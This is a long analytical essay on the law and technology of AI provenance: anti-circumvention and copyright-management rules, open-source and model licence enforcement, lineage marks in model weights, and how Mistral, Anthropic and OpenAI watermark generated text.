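Exemptions also expire. Authors Alliance complains in *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that researchers who analyse large collections of books and films have no permanent right to bypass the locks on them, because trade associations can oppose the exemption every three years. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said it would recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Opponents had challenged the one for repairing medical devices, so its supporters must make their case again. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office, has told Congress that it could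 make some exemptions permanent, including one for repairing farm machinery (*US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*).

### Who gets sued

Most of the well-known defendants, including Corley, RealNetworks and ElcomSoft, supplied tools. Similarly, Denuvo has sued voices38, who publishes cracks for others to use. The heaviest punishment of recent years was the 40-month prison sentence an American court gave Gary Bowser in 2022. Bowser, a Canadian, belonged to a group that sold devices for running pirated games on Nintendo consoles.

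The penalties in section 1203 help explain this pattern. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device sold. Someone who unlocks one film at home therefore risks at most $2,500, far less than a federal lawsuit would cost the studio. A company that sells 10,000 copies of an unlocking program risks between $2 million and $25 million. Criminal penalties apply only to people who break the law wilfully and for commercial or financial gain, which excludes most home users.

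Private circumvention is also hard to detect, because a person who unlocks a disc at home exposes nothing to investigators. American record companies pursued about 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008, but for sharing songs, which exposed their internet addresses.

Companies now use section 1201 against each other over data for AI. In October 2026 a Californian judge allowed a case to proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The plaintiffs say ByteDance bypassed YouTube's protection to collect millions of videos for training. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's case against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results, but let Google file it again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*.

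### What section 1202 protects

Section 1202 protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it. Numbers or links that lead to this information count too. Without permission, nobody may intentionally remove or alter the information, or distribute copies knowing that someone else has removed it.

The person must also know that this will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement, though in a civil case reasonable grounds to know are enough. A website that removes a photographer's name from a picture to sell unlicensed copies meets both parts of this double knowledge requirement, while someone who accidentally loses the name when shrinking a family photo meets neither. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, at least ten times those for circumvention.

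Section 1202 protects marks that identify the person who made or owns a work, but its definition of protected information excludes personal information about the user of a work or copy. It therefore probably doesn't cover the buyer's details in an iTunes song or the watermark that ties a screener to an Academy voter.

In *Beyond Infringement*, Bersh (2026) argues that section 1202 reaches too far. Plaintiffs don't have to show that copyright protects the material, courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defence, and judges apply the knowledge requirement so loosely that it hardly limits claims. Bersh wants courts to hold AI companies liable only when a model's output exactly matches a work it was trained on.

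The Ninth Circuit also read section 1202 narrowly in September 2026, but on different grounds. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding tool Copilot sometimes reproduced their published code almost word for word, without their names or licence terms. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that Copilot had not removed this information, because section 1202 requires removal from a copy of an existing protected work and Copilot creates a new work that never contained it. The court declined to consider whether the companies had removed the information during training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the result on behalf of EFF, which had filed a brief in the case.

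The ruling was about programmers' names, but the same reasoning would protect someone who runs an open-weight model with its watermark switched off, because each picture is new and never had a mark to remove. Section 1202 could apply only to a person who takes the mark off a picture that has one.

### AI output without an author

Even then, a claim under section 1202 would usually fail in the United States, because copyright does not protect purely machine-made work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeal court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025, holding that a work must have a human author in the first instance.

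The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), giving no reasons. The appeal court's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

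If a picture has no copyright, copying it isn't infringement, so removing its watermark can't help anyone infringe. Bersh's point that plaintiffs need not show copyright solves this problem only if judges ignore the second half of the knowledge requirement. A mark that means only "made by AI" may also not count as copyright management information, because it doesn't name an author or owner.

Copyright can still protect what a person adds to an AI output. The Copyright Office said in 2025 that prompts alone are generally not enough, but that people can own their edits, their arrangement of the material, or their own drawing where it remains visible in the result. An illustrator who reworks an AI image and signs the provenance record could use section 1202 against someone who removes the record to sell copies. A forged photograph of a politician has no such owner, and the person who made it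 is often the one who wants the mark removed.

Chinese courts have been more willing to find an author. In Li v. Liu (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, owned the copyright because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices. A blogger had used the picture after removing a watermark that identified the man's account on the social media site where he had posted it. The site, not the model, had added the watermark. The court treated its removal as a breach of his right to be credited. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

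### Rules written for AI marks

China and India protect the label whether or not anyone owns the content, which avoids the copyright problem. The proposed American COPIED Act (Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media) would do the same.

| Rule | Removal it forbids | Who is liable | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a required label, or supplying tools or services for this | Any person or organisation | None specifically for research or privacy | Regulators have announced action against apps and accounts over missing labels |
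| India's amended IT rules, in force since February 2026 | Enabling people to alter, suppress or remove a label or embedded identifier | Online services that let people make or alter synthetic media | Routine editing and good-faith educational or research material, but not tests of the marks themselves | No widely reported penalty for removal |
| COPIED Act, proposed in 2024 and again in 2025 | Knowingly removing, altering or disabling provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice | Anyone, and large platforms even without a deceptive purpose | Research into a platform's own security, but none for privacy | None, because Congress has not passed it |

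China's ban is the broadest of the three and the only one that expressly covers anyone who supplies removal tools. Researchers have to rely for protection on the word "maliciously", which the measures don't define. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

The rules do let a user ask an AI service for output without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The service must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling, then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can then identify who requested the unlabelled content, but only if it came from a company's service.

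Someone who runs an open-weight model privately in China has no service provider to add the label. The measures still require people to declare AI content when they post it online, and platforms must check for hidden labels and signs of AI generation. If a platform finds signs but no label or declaration, it must tell readers that it suspects the content is synthetic. Under this rule, platforms can mistakenly label a person's own work as suspected AI content.

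The Indian rules bind only services. A service that breaks them risks losing its protection from liability for what users post. This is a serious threat to a large platform but means little to someone who runs a downloaded model at home and offers no service. The rules cover sound, pictures and video but not plain text.

The COPIED Act would require companies that offer AI tools to give users the option of attaching provenance information. The FTC, state attorneys general and owners of the content could sue. The requirement of a deceptive commercial purpose would protect most researchers, along with people who remove marks to stay anonymous. It would also protect a political forger, unless the forgery served some commercial purpose. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

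### Should removal be illegal?

Supporters of a removal ban can point to the businesses it would stop. When OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in autumn 2025, websites offering to remove the visible watermark appeared within about a week. Such sites need customers to find them and often take payments, so a regulator can find them too. RealNetworks had to withdraw its DVD copier even though free programs did the same job, and a removal ban would probably make app stores and established software firms withdraw removal tools. Casual users would then have to look harder for a tool, and some would not bother.

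The ban would do much less to stop people who work alone. To punish someone for removing a watermark, a prosecutor must prove that the content once had one. A company that runs a closed model may have a record of the original, but if the model ran on the suspect's own computer, there may be no marked copy for comparison, and the suspect can say that the software never added a mark. A removal ban therefore needs a separate duty to add the mark, and someone would have to enforce that duty against the same anonymous person.

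If the ban covered tools regardless of purpose, much of the harm would fall on research. Researchers can convincingly test whether a watermark survives an attack only by attacking it, and others need their code to check the result. Publishing that code could count as supplying a removal tool. Developers would then hear about fewer weaknesses in their watermarks, while criminals would keep looking for them. The Dresden app that masks printer dots raises a similar problem, because a counterfeiter could use it as easily as a whistleblower.

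An exception modelled on the one for encryption research would not be enough, because researchers would have to seek permission from the company whose watermark they want to break, and amateurs would be unsure whether they qualified. A better law would forbid companies to sell or advertise removal services for deceptive use, and would punish individuals only when they remove a mark to deceive. Deception would be harder to prove than removal, but prosecutors would have to prove it anyway in a serious case such as fraud.

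## Enforcing licence terms on free software and open models

Free software programmers have spent more than twenty years enforcing rules on copies they don't control. Anyone can download their software, but the programmers keep the copyright. A company that distributes the software therefore needs their permission, which the licence grants on certain conditions. Developers of open-weight models have borrowed this arrangement, and California's marking law relies on it by requiring developers to pass on a duty through their licences.

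### Conditions a court will enforce

The GNU General Public License (GPL) covers Linux and much of the other software inside routers and televisions. Anyone may run GPL software, or change it for private use, without any obligation. A company that distributes it, even inside a device, must offer customers the source code so that they can study and change the program. Under version 2, released in 1991, a company that breaks the conditions automatically loses its licence, so every further device it sells infringes copyright.

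Until 2008, American programmers could not be sure that breaking such a condition was copyright infringement. Robert Jacobsen had published model-train control software under a similar licence, the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer, who sold competing software, used some of Jacobsen's files without describing his changes or including the licence information, as Stanford CIS recounts. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract. Jacobsen wanted it treated as infringement because, he argued in *Jacobsen v Katzer*, a court could then presume irreparable harm and order Katzer to stop.

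The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed with Jacobsen that the terms were conditions of the permission to copy, not just promises. According to Jacobsen's filing, published by his software project, JMRI, no appellate court had interpreted an open source licence before. The trial court then denied him an injunction because it found too little evidence of harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

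### Routers, televisions and other products

Harald Welte, a German programmer who worked on the Linux firewall netfilter, had already shown that enforcing the GPL could stop a product's sale. In 2004 a Munich court barred the network equipment company Sitecom from distributing a router with his code unless it followed the licence. Two years later, D-Link agreed to stop distributing a storage device that broke the GPL but refused to pay Welte's expenses, arguing that the licence was not binding. A Frankfurt court ordered it to pay them, including the cost of buying and testing the device. By then Welte's project had settled about 100 other cases without a judgment.

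In the United States, most early lawsuits concerned BusyBox, a small collection of utilities common in household devices. Its programmers Erik Andersen and Rob Landley sued Monsoon Multimedia, a maker of video equipment, in September 2007. Monsoon settled within six weeks, agreeing to publish the source code, appoint someone to oversee compliance, tell its customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. A later lawsuit named 14 companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. One of them, Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 the court ordered it to pay $90,000 in damages and stop distributing BusyBox.

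All these defendants sold products that a programmer could buy and examine. Customers often noticed the problem first, when they asked for source code and got none. Enforcers could then search the device's software for parts of a program they knew well.

Most companies corrected the problem once someone complained. The National Law Review notes that advocacy groups usually settle open source disputes out of court. The programmers mainly wanted the source code, and some companies had broken the licence only because a supplier gave them software without it. Suing these companies for large sums might have persuaded others to avoid free software. In 2015 two leading enforcers, the Free Software Foundation and Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), published principles that made lawsuits a last resort and put compliance ahead of money.

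Patrick McHardy, another netfilter programmer, did not follow this custom. Companies complained that he had them sign promises with penalty clauses, then claimed the penalties when he found further breaches. The netfilter project suspended him from its core team in 2016.

### Vizio and the rights of buyers

A lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) against the television maker Vizio concerns whether customers can enforce the GPL themselves. SFC had received complaints about Vizio's televisions since 2012, according to SFC's *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*. It bought one in 2018 and found GPL software on it. Vizio made six attempts to supply the source code, none of which satisfied SFC, according to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*.

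The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) sued Vizio in October 2021 as a buyer, so it needed the GPL to be a contract that buyers could enforce. Vizio argued that the GPL was only a copyright licence and moved the case to federal court. LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports that a federal judge sent it back in May 2022. SFC wants the source code and says it is not seeking money.

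Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* describes two recent rulings. In December 2025 the judge held that version 2 of the GPL does not require Vizio to let owners reinstall changed software or to keep the television working if they do. SFC calls this ruling irrelevant because it says it never claimed that a changed television must keep working. In February 2026 the judge left the main dispute to a jury, which would have to decide whether the GPL gives buyers a right to the source code and whether Vizio separately promised it by offering it on request in a menu on the television. The court had cancelled an earlier trial date at short notice, and PPC Land's preview gave the new date as 10 August 2026.

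The December ruling lets Vizio publish its code while locking the television against changed versions. Version 3 of the GPL, from 2007, prevents such locks on consumer products by requiring manufacturers to supply the information needed to install changed software. It also has a clause stating that GPL software does not count as a protective lock under anti-circumvention law. A developer could not use that licence to make a run-time watermark compulsory, because it guarantees users the freedom to remove the watermark.

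### What AI licences forbid

Many model developers want to control use as well as distribution. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people download, change and share a model but forbid certain uses, and anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences of this kind, including the one for Llama 2, and found that almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal use.

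A few of these clauses are already provenance rules. The licence for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by the BigScience research collaboration, requires anyone who publishes its output to say clearly that a machine generated it. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama forbids users from presenting Llama's output as human-made. Neither clause requires a watermark, so readers have to rely on the user's honesty.

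Since Llama 3.1, Meta's licences have also required anyone who uses Llama to build a model and distributes it to begin the new model's name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a Llama model need separate permission to use it. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

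The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion goes further and reserves a right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise". In practice both terms depend on the user's cooperation.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had ordinary open source licences. McDuff and colleagues support use restrictions but describe tools for checking whether people obey them as "severely lacking". Methods for finding copied code can show that a product contains a restricted model, but not whether its owner is using the model to harass someone.

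### How licences change along the way

Licence terms often disappear before anyone can break them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "license drift" in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for software projects that used the more popular models. They found 136,375 projects that ran at least one of 6,999 models, and compared each project's licence with the model's.

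| Type of licence on the model | Projects that kept the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive (few conditions beyond credit) | 91.9% |
| Copyleft, such as the GPL | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| AI-specific, such as RAIL or Llama | 0.4% |

Jewitt and colleagues counted licence conflicts in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a model with an AI-specific licence was part of a project with a permissive licence. The other conflicts affected about 5% of all links.

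The 35.5% probably overstates how often programmers break a licence. A project's licence covers the programmer's own code, and many programs contain no copy of the model and download it from Hugging Face when they run. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict because AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. But Llama's licence, for example, requires this of people who distribute the model or a product containing it, and a programmer whose code only names Llama may do neither. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which leave out AI-specific restrictions, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of links.

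The 0.4% figure is still a problem for anyone who relies on licences to pass on a duty to mark outputs. Even if the programmer did nothing wrong, a person who copies the project sees a permissive licence and may never learn that the model has restrictions.

Modified versions of a model raise fewer doubts, because their weights are altered copies of the original developer's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of original models and their descendants among about 2 million models on Hugging Face. It found an order of licences that 84% of the changes followed, and seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive. People who relicensed a descendant therefore tended to choose fewer restrictions. The study concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

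### Why model developers have not sued

Little evidence supports that fear. There is no public record of a developer suing a licensee for breaking the terms of an open-weight model's licence. Developers have occasionally complained in public. In one case, a team released Llama3-V in 2024 without properly crediting the Chinese model it was derived from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team admitted this after public criticism and withdrew the model, according to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025).

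Meta has used copyright against people who spread its weights. It offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it within about a week. Meta then sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the leaked weights. GitHub removed the program, but the weights remained easy to find. Mistral, a French developer, responded more mildly when a customer's employee leaked one of its early models in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested that the person who posted the model might consider giving Mistral credit.

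Free software programmers could win the source code they wanted by suing, but a model developer has less to gain from a lawsuit. If a user publishes fake reviews written with a free model, the developer has probably lost no money, and suing might scare off other users. The people who were deceived have more reason to sue but are not parties to the licence. A win for the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) would strengthen the argument that outsiders can enforce a licence, though SFC bought the product in its case, and the deceived people may have no similar connection.

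### Does anyone own the weights?

A developer who sued might also find it has no copyright in the weights. American copyright requires a human author and some originality. People choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. Developers can't rely on the cost of training either, because the Supreme Court held in Feist v. Rural (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not create copyright.

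Developers can reply that a camera also works automatically, yet the photographer owns the copyright in the picture because of choices about subject, angle and light. I find this comparison weak, because the photographer's choices are visible in the picture, whereas nobody chose any particular weight for what it expresses. Developers can also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright protects. This argument is better, but programs also need a human author. American courts have not yet settled whether copyright protects model weights.

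European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment. It probably doesn't cover model weights, because the European Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting existing data, does not count, and training creates the weights.

If copyright protects the weights, a developer can act against anyone who copies them without permission, including people who never saw the licence. It can send takedown notices to hosting platforms, and an American court can award up to $150,000 for wilful infringement of a work registered in time. Without copyright, the developer has only a contract with whoever accepted the terms. Someone who gets the weights from a friend may never have accepted them, and the developer would have to prove a loss on a model it gave away.

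Not every breach of a licence infringes copyright. In MDY v. Blizzard, the Ninth Circuit held that players who used a program to play *World of Warcraft* for them broke Blizzard's terms but did not infringe its copyright, because the conduct Blizzard had forbidden did not involve copying or another of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Llama's naming rule covers the distribution of derived models, which does involve one of those rights, much as Jacobsen's conditions applied when Katzer distributed his files. The rule against passing off output as human work concerns what a person does after the model has run. Breaking it would probably be only a breach of contract, so the clause closest to a provenance duty is among the hardest to enforce.

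A Chinese case shows that a developer may also be able to use unfair competition law to stop a competitor, without owning copyright in the model's weights. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, sued the company behind a rival app over a filter that turned photographs into cartoons. The two models had nearly the same structure and parameters, and in 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin under unfair competition law. The case provides little evidence about open licences, because Douyin had never released its model for others to use.

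### Proving that a product contains a model

A developer who wants to enforce a licence against a company first has to show that the company's product contains the developer's model. This can be harder than finding BusyBox in a router, because further training changes the weights, and a company that offers the model online never shows the weights to its customers.

The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using images it had not published. Llama3-V could read them too and made similar mistakes. This was unusual evidence that Llama3-V descended from the team's model, and it meant the private training data had accidentally served as a lineage mark.

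Developers can also add lineage marks deliberately. A common kind makes the model give a set reply to a secret query. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving the set reply to each query, independently of the others, the probability of it giving five correct replies in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The developer would also need a record of the queries and replies dated before the dispute, since anyone can search a model for odd behaviour and claim to have put it there.

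*SAME* tries to make such a mark survive further training. The developer teaches the model a private code in which every word has a secret numerical form, and checks ownership by sending the model queries in that code. After further training to classify film reviews, a marked 8-billion-parameter model still gave the set reply every time, and its accuracy on the reviews was 95.07%, against 95.34% for an unmarked model. Several older kinds of mark also worked every time, but their designers had to tailor them to the film reviews. Ordinary typed questions can't carry the code, so the developer needs access to the part of the model that turns words into numbers. A company under suspicion is unlikely to grant that access unless a court orders it.

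Checking for a mark in the weights themselves requires even more access. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a scheme for models that several people have changed in turn. Each contributor adds a mark with a private key and can later check for it without anyone else's key, but the check requires the complete weights. It shows whose marks remain but not the order in which people added them, so it could not by itself settle which of two companies had copied the other.

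All these tests examine a model, not its output. A model with a secret reply writes ordinary letters without any mark, so a developer could prove that its model runs a company's chatbot but not tell whether the chatbot wrote a particular letter.

*Mark Your LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared secret-reply marks with text watermarks embedded in a model's weights. Secret replies could effectively reveal a copied model but not forbidden use of its output. Text watermarks could help reveal both, but they were less likely to survive further training and harmed the model's performance more.

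## Watermarks added by the software that runs an open model

A developer who publishes a model's weights can also publish code that watermarks the model's outputs as it runs, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use that code. Developers first tried this with images in 2022 and with text in 2024.

### Stable Diffusion and SynthID-Text

Stability AI and its academic partners released the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, together with example code for running it. The code hid a short text naming the model in each picture it generated, so that viewers could recognise the picture as machine-made. Anyone with the right software could check a picture for this text without a secret key. The text was the same for every user, so it did not identify who had made the picture.

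Many people soon ran the model with other programs. Diffusers, a popular set of tools from Hugging Face, kept the example code's filter for explicit pictures but not its watermark. When Stability AI released the larger Stable Diffusion XL in 2023, Diffusers included a watermark, but only for users who had installed a separate package.

Nobody appears to have counted how many later tools kept the original watermarking step. The closest evidence is *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), which examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority of providers marked their images adequately. Open weights cannot fully explain this, because companies that ran their own generators could easily have added a mark. Many providers apparently saw little reason to mark images before the law required it.

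Google DeepMind published the code for its SynthID-Text watermark in October 2024, and Hugging Face added it to Transformers, its widely used software for running language models. The watermark is off by default, and a developer who turns it on must supply a secret key and train a detector for that key. The detector sorts text into watermarked, unwatermarked and uncertain. Google acknowledged that SynthID-Text would not directly stop determined wrongdoers.

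SynthID-Text's secret key makes its watermark harder to forge than Stable Diffusion's fixed text, but someone who finds the output can't check it for the watermark without the developer's help.

### Marking at Mistral

The French developer Mistral sells hosted services and publishes open-weight models. It released open watermarking software in summer 2026. On 2 December, the day a European grace period for older AI systems ended, it announced marking and detection in its own products.

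According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in Vibe, the company's chat app, even for other companies' models that Mistral hosts there. The only exceptions are models that transcribe speech or read text from images. Marking is off by default in the API, through which other companies' software uses Mistral's models, and a customer must ask for it with each request. It is also off by default in Studio, Mistral's platform for building applications, but an organisation can switch it on. Mistral says some of these customers may prefer to use their own marking.

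Customers who run Mistral's products on their own servers can use the same tools, but they have to supply the secret values for the watermark and sign files with their own certificate. They must also keep old keys to recognise earlier watermarks. People who only download the weights have no such arrangement with Mistral and can run them with any software.

Anyone can check a text on Mistral's public verification page. A positive result means the text probably contains output from one of Mistral's services. It does not show who asked for the text or how much of it the model wrote, and Mistral warns that the detector may flag a whole document because of one generated passage. One can conclude little from a negative result, even about whether Mistral's own models wrote the text, since an API customer may have left marking off.

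When the customer holds the watermark keys, the customer controls who can check for the watermark. Suppose a newspaper runs a Mistral model on its own servers and marks the output. The newspaper can test whether a leaked draft came from its system, but its readers can't test its articles unless it gives them a detector. Mistral's public page presumably can't detect the newspaper's marks either, because Mistral doesn't have the keys. If someone accused the newspaper of passing off machine-written articles as human work, only the newspaper could run the test.

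Metadata is more useful to outsiders here, because anyone can see whose certificate signed a file.

### How Mistral's watermark works and performs

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the watermark Keyrings and its detector, TextOrca. Keyrings replaces the random numbers that the software uses to choose a word with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Unlike the green-list method, it does not favour any group of words.

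In simplified form, each possible token v has a probability p from the model and gets a number u between 0 and 1 from the key. The software picks the token with the highest value of

u^(1/p)

To someone without the key, the u values look random, and each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. But the chosen tokens tend to have high u values, and a detector with the key can recalculate those values. A chosen token with probability p has an average u of 1/(1 + p), compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. If the model gave two tokens a probability of 1/2 each, the average rises to 2/3. If it gave one token a probability of 1, the average stays at 1/2 and the token provides no evidence. The detector adds up these small differences over the whole text.

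With a single key, this method would produce the same answer to the same prompt every time, because the key and the preceding words determine every choice. Mistral therefore keeps several sets of keys, up to 64 in its tests, and picks one at random for each request. Sander and colleagues use two keys in Meta's TextSeal for the same reason. More sets make the answers more varied but detection harder, because the detector has to try every set, which makes accidental matches more likely.

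In tests on Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, TextOrca detected 91–95% of watermarked answers that were 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) long. Mistral aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the schemes reduced variety by a similar amount, Keyrings did better than SynthID-Text, OpenAI's textGrain and a newer version of TextSeal, including on two of the Chinese Qwen models. Mistral also used the proof checker Lean to verify the scheme's mathematical guarantees.

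The false positive rate matters a great deal when most of the texts are unmarked. If a publisher checks 10,000 documents of about this length and 500 carry the watermark, the detector would flag 465 of the marked documents at a true positive rate of 93%. It would also wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,500, or 95 if its false positive rate were 1%.

These rates apply only to intact answers from someone who left the watermark on.

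### Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text years earlier. By 2024, it had kept working prototypes unreleased for about two years (Willison 2024), although a survey it commissioned in April 2023 found four-to-one support for a detection tool. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told the company they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Makers of DVD players faced similar competition over region codes. The new European duty weakens OpenAI's reason for holding back because it also applies to the company's main rivals.

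Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text on 2 August 2026, when the duty took effect. Its watermark is a version of SynthID, according to Information Age. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the marks apply worldwide, both in Anthropic's own products and when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers can't opt out. Anthropic has since added the watermark to older models, though on some of them it may be unreliable when customers change certain settings.

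OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October and left more of the choice to customers. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex would carry the watermark in the European Union within weeks. Elsewhere, nothing would change by default. Customers of OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default, as it is in Mistral's API.

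The textGrain scheme deliberately leaves some of the choice of words to chance. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, gave 樊 (2026) the example of a model that is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance of "warm" is still 50%, but with any one key the text leans slightly towards certain words.

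Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, shows how much freedom this costs. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. A 70–30 choice has

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

so the watermark in Li's example uses up about 0.12 bits of the model's freedom. OpenAI sets a budget for this loss. A larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect but repeated answers more alike.

At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. In another test with 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. So even a company that completely controls generation loses many of its watermarks when people rewrite the text.

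| Where the model runs | Text watermark by default | Who can change this | Who can check the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, worldwide | On | Anthropic | Approved organisations |
| ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | On for eligible text | OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| OpenAI's API | Off | The customer | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral's Vibe | On | Mistral | Anyone |
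| Mistral's API and Studio | Off | The customer | Anyone |
| Mistral's products on a customer's servers | Customer must set it up | The customer | Whoever has the customer's keys |
| Downloaded weights with other software | Depends on the software | The user | Whoever has the key, if there is a mark |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a watermark for open-weight models. Anthropic's commitments cover Claude models that customers use through Anthropic or its cloud partners, and they don't mention open-weight releases. OpenAI does publish open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, free under a permissive licence. Its announced watermark rollout covers ChatGPT, Codex, the API and cloud services, but not copies of gpt-oss that people run on their own computers. OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source, so people who run gpt-oss may eventually be able to add the watermark if they want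 to.

In 2024, well before the European duty took effect, Christ, Gunn and colleagues wrote that existing run-time methods could not be applied to open models and proposed changing the weights instead.

### What users object to

Some users complained that watermarking would make Claude a worse writer. According to IT-Online, Anthropic replied that it had found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. Anthropic also cited Google's trial with Gemini users, and a study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. OpenAI and Mistral likewise found no meaningful loss on standard tests of their models. In August, *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected the complaint.

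The evidence is good for single answers, but someone who asks for 20 slogans in 20 separate requests might get a less varied set. Mistral and OpenAI try to limit this loss of variety, though most users would probably never notice it.

A second complaint is that Anthropic marks text that a person wrote and Claude only corrected. *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026) points out that European law exempts tools that help with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, but Anthropic marks their output anyway. The watermark works at the level of the model, which cannot reliably distinguish editing from writing. Anthropic says a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text, and that Claude may not be the original author.

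Anthropic's explanation is accurate, but it won't help a student whose teacher treats a positive result as proof of cheating. Li told 樊 that the watermark should prompt further checking and cannot show how much of a text is machine-written. The problem may be smaller for light corrections than Stan suggests. A model that copies out an essay and fixes a few commas has almost no choice of words, so the watermark will usually be too faint to detect. Students who ask for smoother sentences run a greater risk, and they probably include many who write in a second language.

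The third complaint is that most people can't check for the marks. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and some others, and plans to widen access. OpenAI says it is keeping its detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. In November, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) found that most people still couldn't test for Claude's mark.

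OpenAI's caution would protect people from false accusations by strangers who misread a result. It also prevents people who receive a suspicious message from making the check that the watermark was meant to provide. A public detector helps people who want to remove the mark, as in the SDMI challenge. Mistral accepted that risk when it opened its verification page. All three companies let anyone check the metadata in files.

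### What a default can achieve

A default mostly affects people who don't care about the watermark. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on a model, and 5% of them change the marking setting, whatever the default. Then 950 companies will mark their output if marking is on by default, compared with 50 if it is off. One company's choice can also apply to a million users who never see the setting.

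Mistral's reason for leaving marking off by default in its API is therefore weak. Customers who have their own marking only need a way to turn Mistral's off. Having it on by default would serve them almost as well, and would also mark the output of customers who never thought about it.

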